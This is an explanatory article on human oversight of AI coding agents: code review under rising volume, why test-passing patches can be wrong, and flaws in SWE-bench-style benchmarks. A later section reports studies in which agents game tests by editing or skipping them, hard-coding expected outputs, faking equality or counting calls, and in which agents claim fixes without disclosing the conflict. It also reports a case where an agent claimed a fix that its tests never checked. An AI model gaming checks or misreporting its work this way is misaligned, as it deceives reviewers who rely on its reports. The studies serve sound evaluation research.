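# Human oversight of autonomous coding agents: review gates, feedback interfaces and measures of patch correctness

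## From task to deployed change: the points where a person can decide

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the source files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and proposes a change with little step-by-step direction. Human oversight of coding agents covers the ways people decide what an agent should work on, what it may do along the way and which of its changes reach users. Software teams developed most of these methods for changes that colleagues wrote by hand, and much of the present difficulty comes from using them at a very different speed.

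### One bug report from start to finish

In an invented example, a panel in an office building is meant to show a green light only when all 32 doors are shut. A night guard reports that the light is green while door 32 is open, and someone on the software team gives the report to a coding agent.

The agent searches the codebase and finds the function that controls the light. (The function comes from an exercise in MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), a course text on testing; the doors are added here.) It takes a list of 32 true-or-false values and should return true only if all of them are true, but its loop stops before checking the last value. The agent edits the loop. A *patch*, or *diff*, is the set of lines that a proposed change adds and removes. The agent then runs the existing tests, perhaps writes another, and opens a *pull request*, which is a patch submitted for checks and review before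 it joins the main code.

Opening the pull request starts the *automated checks*, usually called continuous integration (CI). These are builds, tests and style checks that run on every pull request. A colleague, another AI system, or both also review the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and this repeats until somebody accepts, rejects or closes the pull request.

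Much of the work between submitting a patch and merging it is small repairs. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists the typical interruptions: a check fails, a reviewer leaves six comments, or the patch conflicts with a change someone else has since merged. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent commonly handles all of these. A patch can therefore change after a person has read it, and their approval strictly covers only the version they read.

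To *merge* a patch is to accept it into the main code. Engineers at Meta say *land* instead, and they call the whole proposal a *diff*. A *maintainer* is a person responsible for a codebase who decides what to merge. A *review gate* is a rule that blocks a merge until a named check or person has approved it. Teams may also sort changes into *risk tiers*, where all changes in a tier need the same amount of review. Meta's automated review system and the Claude Code team both do this. A spelling correction on a help page would presumably be in a lower tier than any change to the door function.

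The fix is now in the main code, but the guard's panel still runs the old version. Releasing the new version is a separate step, which large companies take gradually. At Meta, a change normally goes through review, tests and a staged rollout, and engineers then watch logs and other signals so that they can go back quickly if something breaks (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Undoing a merged change is called a *revert*. If the light still malfunctions, the team has an *escaped defect*, a fault that passed every gate and was found after the merge.

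### What a passing test establishes

A software test runs code on an input and compares the actual result with an expected one. *Testing Overview*, Bender's account of testing at Google, gives an example a few lines long, which tells a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and compares the result with −3. The test passes if the two match and fails otherwise. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests. Because the tests are code, a machine can run them all every time someone makes a change.

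Tests work well enough that few people propose doing without them. Bender describes the team behind Google's web server, which in 2005 was struggling so much that at one point more than 80% of its releases contained faults that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's lead began to require tests with every change. Within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the number of changes reached a new record every quarter. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one team, reported by its own company, but the effect is large.

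Still, a test suite only samples a program's intended behaviour. The door function has 2<sup>32</sup> possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and according to MIT's text, multiplying two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup>. The programmer in the exercise tests the faulty function with all values true, then with values alternating between false and true, and both tests pass. The function gives a wrong answer only when the first 31 values are true and the last is false, so a test picked at random would find the fault about once in 4.3 billion tries.

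A manufacturer can test 1% of its hard drives and infer the defect rate of the rest. As the MIT text explains, this inference assumes that defects are spread fairly evenly, which software faults aren't. A program may work correctly over a huge range of inputs and fail at a single boundary. Good testers therefore choose inputs deliberately and look hardest at places like the first and last items of a list. Someone also has to supply the right expected result and make the test check it, because a test can execute a faulty line without checking what the line produced.

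### Plausible patches and correct ones

Suppose the agent writes a test for the guard's complaint, with 31 doors shut, door 32 open and an expected answer of false. This is a *reproduction test*, which fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The two older tests serve as *regression tests*, which check that what worked before still works.

Now suppose the agent shifts the whole loop forward by one step instead of making it one step longer. The loop then checks door 32 but no longer checks door 2. All three tests pass, but the panel will show green when door 2 is open, which it never did before.

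That is a *plausible patch*, one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from research on automated program repair. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) used it in this sense, and called a patch correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". For agents that also build new features, a slightly wider definition is more useful, in which a *correct patch* does what the task requires and breaks nothing that worked. Plausibility depends on the test suite, so the same patch would stop being plausible if someone added a test in which only door 2 is open.

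How often a patch passes its tests but is still wrong depends on the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an audit of 877 plausible (test-passing) patches that three systems produced for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. When the auditors ran all the developers' available tests, 68 patches (about 8%) turned out to be wrong. Patches that passed this wider suite could still be wrong, because it too checks only some of the program's behaviour.

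A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong patch and a *false rejection* when it fails a correct one. A second agent might repair the panel by counting the open doors and showing green at zero. Its patch would give the right answer on every input, but would still fail if a test called a helper function that exists only in the developers' repair. Wu and colleagues warn about tests that depend in this way on one particular solution. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' versions, so resemblance to the developers' fix is a poor definition of correctness.

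Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. If every test must pass, adding tests can reduce but never increase the number of patches accepted from a fixed set. Whether the new rejections are correct depends on whether the new tests expect the right behavior. The same terms apply to human reviewers. A colleague who skims the door patch, sees that the loop now reaches the last door and approves it has made a false acceptance.

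### Five places to step in

A person can intervene at five points in the life of a change.

| Point | What the person has to go on | What the person can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent writes code | The bug report, perhaps a plan from the agent | Whether to do the task, what would count as done, what the agent must leave alone |
| While the agent works | The files it opens, the commands it runs, its questions | Whether to permit a step, redirect the agent or stop it |
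| At the finished patch | The diff, the test results, the agent's description | What to question and what to send back |
| At the merge decision | Check results, approvals, the risk tier | Whether to merge, wait or refuse |
| After release | Logs, error rates, complaints | Whether to extend the release, repair the fault or revert |

In the door case, one sentence in the original task ("the light must never be green while any door is open") would have given the agent and every later checker something to test against. An attentive reader of the finished patch would notice that the loop's start and end had both changed. After release, the team would learn about door 2 from another guard or from a break-in. Bender notes that a fault generally costs more the later it is caught. But there is less to review at the early points, and a sound plan can still lead to wrong code, so it makes little sense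 to put all the human effort into a single point.

The third and fourth points, reading the patch and merging it, are separate decisions, although on a small team one colleague often does both in the same sitting. Reading produces comments and a better patch. The person who merges decides whether the patch enters the main code, and can do so based on checks and other people's approvals without reading any of it. As the number of changes grows, more merge decisions have to be made this way.

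### Why people can no longer read everything

Code review used to keep up with code production without anyone planning for it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) attributes this to code taking longer to write than to check, which let experienced engineers review everything their juniors produced. Checking code now takes longer than writing it, because agents write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

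The steepest published growth is at Anthropic, which builds the agents. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's own chart, which shows around 1,000 merges per weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The reported comparison therefore appears to set a monthly average against a record day. With 17,000 as the September figure, the growth since May is nearly sevenfold in a little over three months.

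As a rough estimate, assuming a reviewer spends only five minutes on each change, 17,000 changes a day would take about 1,400 hours to read. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At eight hours a week each, Anthropic would need nearly 900 reviewers. It would have needed 130 in May.

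Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year and diffs per developer rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the increase in diffs to agentic AI. Together, the two figures suggest about three times as much code per developer, though this is a rough estimate because the first figure covers only the diffs that people landed. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

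Under this pressure, teams often merge changes without reading them, though nobody has decided to drop review. *Agentic Code Review* cites telemetry from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI more heavily. Faros sells into this market, as the essay warns, so the exact number deserves some suspicion, but the increase is consistent with what Meta reports.

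### The two jobs of code review

What a team loses when people stop reading code depends on why they read it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, gives two purposes for review: finding and fixing faults before they ship, and building a shared understanding of the code across the team. The second is easy to forget because it happens as a side effect. The colleague who reviews the door patch, for example, learns how the panel works and can repair it when the author is on holiday.

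The official purpose of code review has always been to find faults. Formal inspection goes back to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan at IBM, which set out a staged process from planning to follow-up. Modern review is far lighter and is worse at finding faults than its reputation suggests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that reviewers' comments mostly concern style, minor improvements and questions about intent. It also cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, which concluded that reviews there seldom caught deep logic errors and were mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

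*The End of Code Review* uses this record to argue that coding agents should take over from human inspectors. The record also gives reason for concern. If people were never very good at catching deep faults, handing that job to machines may do little harm, but nobody is now assigned the job people did do well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a causal theory from practitioners' writing, proposes that automated review weakens shared ownership and the transfer of knowledge. It also describes a loop in which people who review less deeply get less practice and so become worse at reviewing. These are hypotheses drawn from opinions, and nobody has yet measured the loop.

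Some survey evidence suggests that review is already doing the second job less well. Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked, 50% agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed. In the same group, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, arguably the part of a codebase that a team most needs to understand in common. Osmani notes in *Agentic Code Review* that none of this arises for a developer working alone, who has no one to share the understanding with.

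## Why a patch that passes its tests may still be wrong

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes how oversight of coding agents comes to depend on the test suite alone as fewer people read patches. An earlier generation of repair tools also searched for patches and judged them only by a test suite, so the results of this approach have been known for over a decade.

### Fifty-five reported repairs, two of them correct

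GenProg, the best known of those tools, contained no language model. It took a faulty C program and its tests, then deleted statements or copied in others from elsewhere in the program until a variant passed. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-tested the 414 reported patches. Only 110 gave the right outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed. Five were correct, and together they repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

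Much of the gap came from how the tests were run and checked. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", and not whether its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the test script. The test harness then discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash, read the rest as zero and accepted the patch.

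Of the 110 patches that actually passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. In several cases, the defect was a safety check that fired when it shouldn't. The suite tested for that error but had no test in which the check needed to fire, so a patch that removed the check passed every test. One such patch to libtiff reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues also built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg.

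These rates don't describe today's agents, which work from a written description of the problem and can produce new logic, but tests still miss incorrect patches in much the same ways.

### Tests that leave out required behaviour

The simplest reason a wrong patch passes is that no test covers the case it gets wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length. The patch passed because the developers' test had values missing from both inputs, and the resulting lists were equally long. If only x has a missing value, the function stops with an error.

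The result is probably worse when x lacks a value in one row and y lacks one in another. The lengths match again, so the code would apparently pair some x values with the wrong y values and draw a slightly wrong curve without warning.

Yu and colleagues looked for more cases of this kind by having a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran the tests on the agents' patches and the developers' own, then inspected differences in the results by hand. They judged the original tests too weak in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller edition of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 170 of the 599 passing patches in Lite (28%) were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 in Verified (16%).

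Those percentages cover only patches for tasks with known weak tests, so the share of all passing patches that are wrong for this reason must be far lower. The patches also came from December 2024 leaderboards. Still, 93 professional developers had screened the Verified tasks before release and let these 26 through. Missing tests are hard to notice, and the developers were mainly looking for vague task descriptions and tests that reject good patches.

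### Checks that never reach their target

A test run can also end without running the relevant test. Tests execute the codebase that the agent has just edited, and a bad edit can stop them from starting.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced several such cases. In one, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, changed a function called `call_command` to use a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function while starting up, so the run crashed before reaching either of the two tests the agent had requested. Four attempts at this issue ended that way. The agent reported the issue as unresolved in three of them and claimed a fix in the other. When Gao let the runner start with the original function and then restored each agent's version, the tests ran and all four patches failed them.

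In another case, the fault was in a helper script for running tests, not in a patch. The script could report "all tests clean" when npm, the program it used to run them, was missing from the machine, because it treated an absence of failures as a pass. Gao removed npm deliberately to provoke this, so the case shows only that the failure is possible.

Errors can enter even later, when software reads the test results. SWE-bench searches the printed log for patterns to determine which tests passed. When the entry for a Django test ran over two lines, SWE-bench recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After Yu and colleagues corrected the log reader and the test lists built with it, 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passing turned out to be wrong.

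### A pass produced by the wrong operation

A test can run to its last line, check something relevant and still pass for the wrong reason. Gao's best example is Django issue 13516.

Programs often collect output in a buffer and send it in batches. Calling `flush()` sends the buffered output immediately. Django's management commands, which developers run from a terminal, print through a wrapper around the real output stream. In the faulty version, calling `flush()` on the wrapper did not flush the underlying stream, so a slow command could print "Working..." and the message might not appear on the screen until much later.

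The developers' test replaces the stream's flush function with a *mock*, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. In outline, the test does this:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The developers fixed the fault by giving the wrapper a `flush()` method that passes the call on to the stream, if the stream has a flush function. Gao ran two small open models on the issue, twice each. Devstral Small 2 wrote an equivalent fix both times. Qwen3-Coder-30B instead added a line at the end of `write()` so that every write flushed the stream, but calling `flush()` on the wrapper still didn't work.

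With Qwen's patch in place, the first line of the test writes "Working..." and the line added by the patch flushes the stream, which the mock records as a call. The second line, the explicit `flush()`, does nothing. The third writes "OK" and flushes again. The test passes because its assertion checks only whether the mock has recorded a call at any time, and it has recorded two. The same test had failed on the old code, as a reproduction test should. The patch also passed the additional official tests that Gao had selected, and the agent declared the issue fixed.

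Two further checks showed differences between the patches. In the first, Gao cleared the mock's record after a write, called `flush()` and looked for a new call, but Qwen's patch produced none. The second used an output object that can write but has no flush function. Django accepted such objects before the patch, but the new line in `write()` calls the missing function and crashes the program.

| Version of the code | Developers' test | Stream flushes caused by the explicit `flush()` | `flush()` works on its own | Output object without a flush function |
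| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Fails | 0 | No | Works |
| Developers' repair | Passes | 1 | Yes | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | 0 | No | Crashes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | 1 | Yes | Works |

Qwen's patch makes every write flush, so someone who only wanted to see "Working..." on time would get that. The crash, which the developers' test could not have revealed, is harder to defend because it breaks something that worked before.

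The developers' own repair still passed after Gao deleted its explicit `flush()` line, the operation the issue was about, so the test is weak even when the patch is right. This is probably because Python flushes an output object when it disposes of it, and the mock recorded that call too. Gao's study covers 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, but the flush case is one issue with one distinct wrong patch, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

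### Fixes fitted to the visible tests

A process that keeps revising code until the tests pass tends to fit those particular tests. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting* and detect it by holding some examples back from training. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) applied the same check to program repair, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool generated from a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired programs using the instructor's tests. Among the patches that passed all of the instructor's tests, the median patch passed only 75% of the generated ones.

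The students had fixed their own programs with the same kind of feedback, and their fixes also overfitted. Neither tool did significantly better than the students. The overfitting therefore seems to come more from using the same tests to build and judge a patch than from who writes it.

Coding agents often write the tests as well as the patch. An agent that misreads the task can make the same mistake in both, so that the wrong patch passes. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks, models checked their patches against machine-written tests before the benchmark's withheld tests were run. Of the patches that passed the machine-written tests, 50 of 229 (22%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) from GPT-4o failed the withheld tests.

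The models then revised their patches against the machine-written tests, and each gained 22 passing patches. Among the patches that passed, Claude had 8 more correct ones and 14 more wrong ones, while GPT-4o had 9 more correct and 13 more wrong. A pass became weaker evidence of correctness, since 25% of Claude's passing patches and 36% of GPT-4o's were now wrong. Both models are old, and the experiment used only one revision loop.

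SpecBench, from May 2026, evaluates newer agents. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and its hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap is wider for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues call this gap *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. But an agent that overlooked how two features interact would leave the same gap, so the gap can't show whether an agent gamed the tests or made an ordinary mistake.

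### Agents that edit or special-case the tests

Some agents game the tests by deleting a failing test, marking it as skipped, or writing code that recognises the test's input and returns a hard-coded expected output. To measure this, researchers need a way to tell such tricks from honest solutions.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat, using tasks that can't be passed honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, but a language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected value, so a test of a prime-number function might require it to report that 7 isn't prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different outputs for the same input. The agents were told to follow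 the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass means that an agent broke its instructions.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Besides editing tests, models special-cased the input ("if x is 7, return false"), returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. Making the test files read-only stops the editing but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the normal tasks.

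The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to flag the task for a person and quit cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Those models date from 2025. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models, and their results at first appear to conflict. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the LiveCodeBench half of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120, always by special-casing. Sonnet cheated only on the 90 one-off tasks, at a rate of 43%. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small tasks written for the study, each with four sound tests and one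 that contradicts the specification. For example, a palindrome checker should ignore punctuation, but one test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Over 120 attempts per model, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

Sonnet 5.5's cheating rate is 43% on one set of tasks and zero on another. Ozer and Nti's tasks are much easier, and with only five tests the contradiction may be more obvious. A cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model, so a team can't assume the same rate in its own codebase.

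How much of this counts as cheating is debatable. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. When they added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts across seven models. That looks more like confusion about which instruction mattered than intent to deceive. However, the three models that had cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time and clearly disclosed it 27% of the time. Whatever the motive, failing to disclose the conflict harms whoever has to decide whether to accept the patch.

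Asking models about the work they have just done seems to help get them to disclose cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted the special case in all 55 cheats in the sample. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it unprompted in none of 52 cheats. General questions about conduct are much less informative. Ozer and Nti first asked seven models about dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the suite looks clean, and the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. GPT-5.6 did not choose it in any version of the questions.

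### Repairs that break something else

A patch can also do what the task asked but break related behavior. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". An agent fixed this by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off. Points with real coordinates then worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which the check was meant to prevent. The developers instead corrected the check itself. GenProg's patch to libtiff had a similar flaw ten years earlier.

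Sometimes a test for the code that a patch breaks already exists, but nobody runs it. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their own fix. One Django task required session data to be written in an older format, and an agent's patch wrote it in a form that Django's existing reader for that format couldn't handle. An existing test of the reader fails on this patch, but SWE-bench skips the file that contains it. This example comes from the same study as the audit of 877 passing patches mentioned earlier. That audit found all 68 of its wrong patches by running existing tests that SWE-bench skips.

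Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look beyond existing tests. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and prompts it to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. It runs each such test 20 times on both patches to exclude unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 30%. The full set of developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

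A patch can differ from the developers' and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the issue, and 6 fixed the issue only in part. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from behaviour the agent had added, and in only 4 from something it had left out.

From these counts the study estimates that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. One can roughly reproduce this figure by applying the 22-in-77 rate to the 260 differing patches, adding the 23 known failures outside that group, and dividing by 877. The estimate counts all 51 uncertain patches as acceptable. If they were all wrong, the same arithmetic would give about 31%. The true rate is presumably closer to the lower figure, but more testing won't narrow the range, because it is wide largely due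 to issue reports too vague to settle what the code should do.

### How the measured rates compare

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figure for coding agents. The researchers strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, partly by generating wrong but convincing patches and writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Wu and colleagues point out that the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks at first checked for details peculiar to the developers' own patch. The SWE-ABS researchers revised or removed these tests before the main count.

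| Study | Where the patches came from | Patches examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg, no language model | 110 that truly passed their tests | 105 wrong (95%) |
| Wang and colleagues, all existing tests | Three agents, around late 2024 | 877 passing | 68 wrong (8%) |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | The same | The same 877 | 260 behave differently (30%); about 11% wrong, by estimate |
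| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | Agents on the December 2024 leaderboard | 584 passing, on 26 weakly tested Verified tasks | 92 wrong (16%) |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | Top 30 agents, early 2026 | 11,041 passing | 2,184 rejected by stronger tests (20%) |

The later study used tougher tests, so the last rows are not evidence that agents became less reliable between 2024 and 2026. None of the counts includes patches that work but that maintainers would decline for other reasons.

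All the SWE-bench figures come from established open-source Python projects with large test suites. Smith and colleagues found that patches fitted to a smaller share of the tests did worse on the held-out tests. A team with less thorough tests can probably expect more wrong patches to get through than these studies found.

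## Comparing agents before use: test scores and maintainers' judgments

A team choosing a coding agent usually looks first at benchmark scores, because they are public and come as a single number. Until early 2026, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, the source of most of the wrong patches described so far.

### How a benchmark scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used for grading. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader then runs two sets of tests on the patched code: reproduction tests for the issue (FAIL_TO_PASS) and regression tests for unrelated features (PASS_TO_PASS). The issue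 counts as resolved only if both sets pass.

An agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes, so the door patch that stopped checking door 2 would count as a full success.

A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that the agent, in one attempt at each task, passed the tests for 300 of 500 past issues from Python projects. A buyer would rather know how many of the agent's patches their colleagues would accept. The tests don't measure whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone, which reviewers also care about.

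### What maintainers made of the patches

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 tasks. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

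The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where these projects normally handle pull requests, without being told which were written by people and which by AI. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files beforehand and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. In the main analysis, METR counted patches that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

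METR mixed 47 of the developers' own fixes for the benchmark's issues in with these pull requests. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. Most of the rejected fixes were close to mergeable, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to a mergeable change. Reviewers this strict will also reject some good AI patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

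The effect is easiest to see with the averages over the five models. METR reports a gap between test scores and acceptance of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Those two figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%:

```
adjusted acceptance:  23% / 0.68  = about 34%
adjusted gap:         58% - 34%   = about 24 points
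```

The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Based on the averages above, that share is about 40% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. That would put the gap at roughly 15 to 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether the project's standards or the reviewer's own explain its larger gap.

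Maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch did not fix the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still failed at the core task. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only in code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in that area.

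For a buyer, the most useful part of METR's study is probably its comparison of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers reviewed a similar number of test-passing patches from each, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Sonnet, but GPT-5's were substantially worse in code quality. METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5's was 39 minutes when judged by the tests and 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, while Sonnet's was 50 minutes and 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

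None of this shows that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no reviewer comments to respond to, whereas a human contributor normally revises. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked their usual automated checks, which could not run on such old versions of the code. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

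METR's data are weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. If it is, rising scores overstate how fast agents are improving as well as how good they are. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. For models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores.

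### Tests that reject correct patches

Test scores can also be too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults in the tests or description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the issue was that pylint, a tool that checks Python code, didn't use type hints when drawing diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

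In another 18.8%, the tests check things that the description leaves out. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. If none of the 82 could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests would be more common.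 Auditing such tasks also tends to miss tests that are too weak.

Some models had also seen the answers in training, because SWE-bench tasks come from public code that model developers train on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify, and the model's reasoning referred to the parameter as part of a later version of Django. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the original fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

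OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This audit also counted tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

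Overly strict and overly weak tests don't affect all agents equally, though their effects may roughly cancel out in an average score. A strict test favours an agent that has memorised the developers' fix, while a weak test favours one that does the minimum to pass. So a difference of a few points between two agents near the top of either benchmark is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

### FrontierCode and the question of merging

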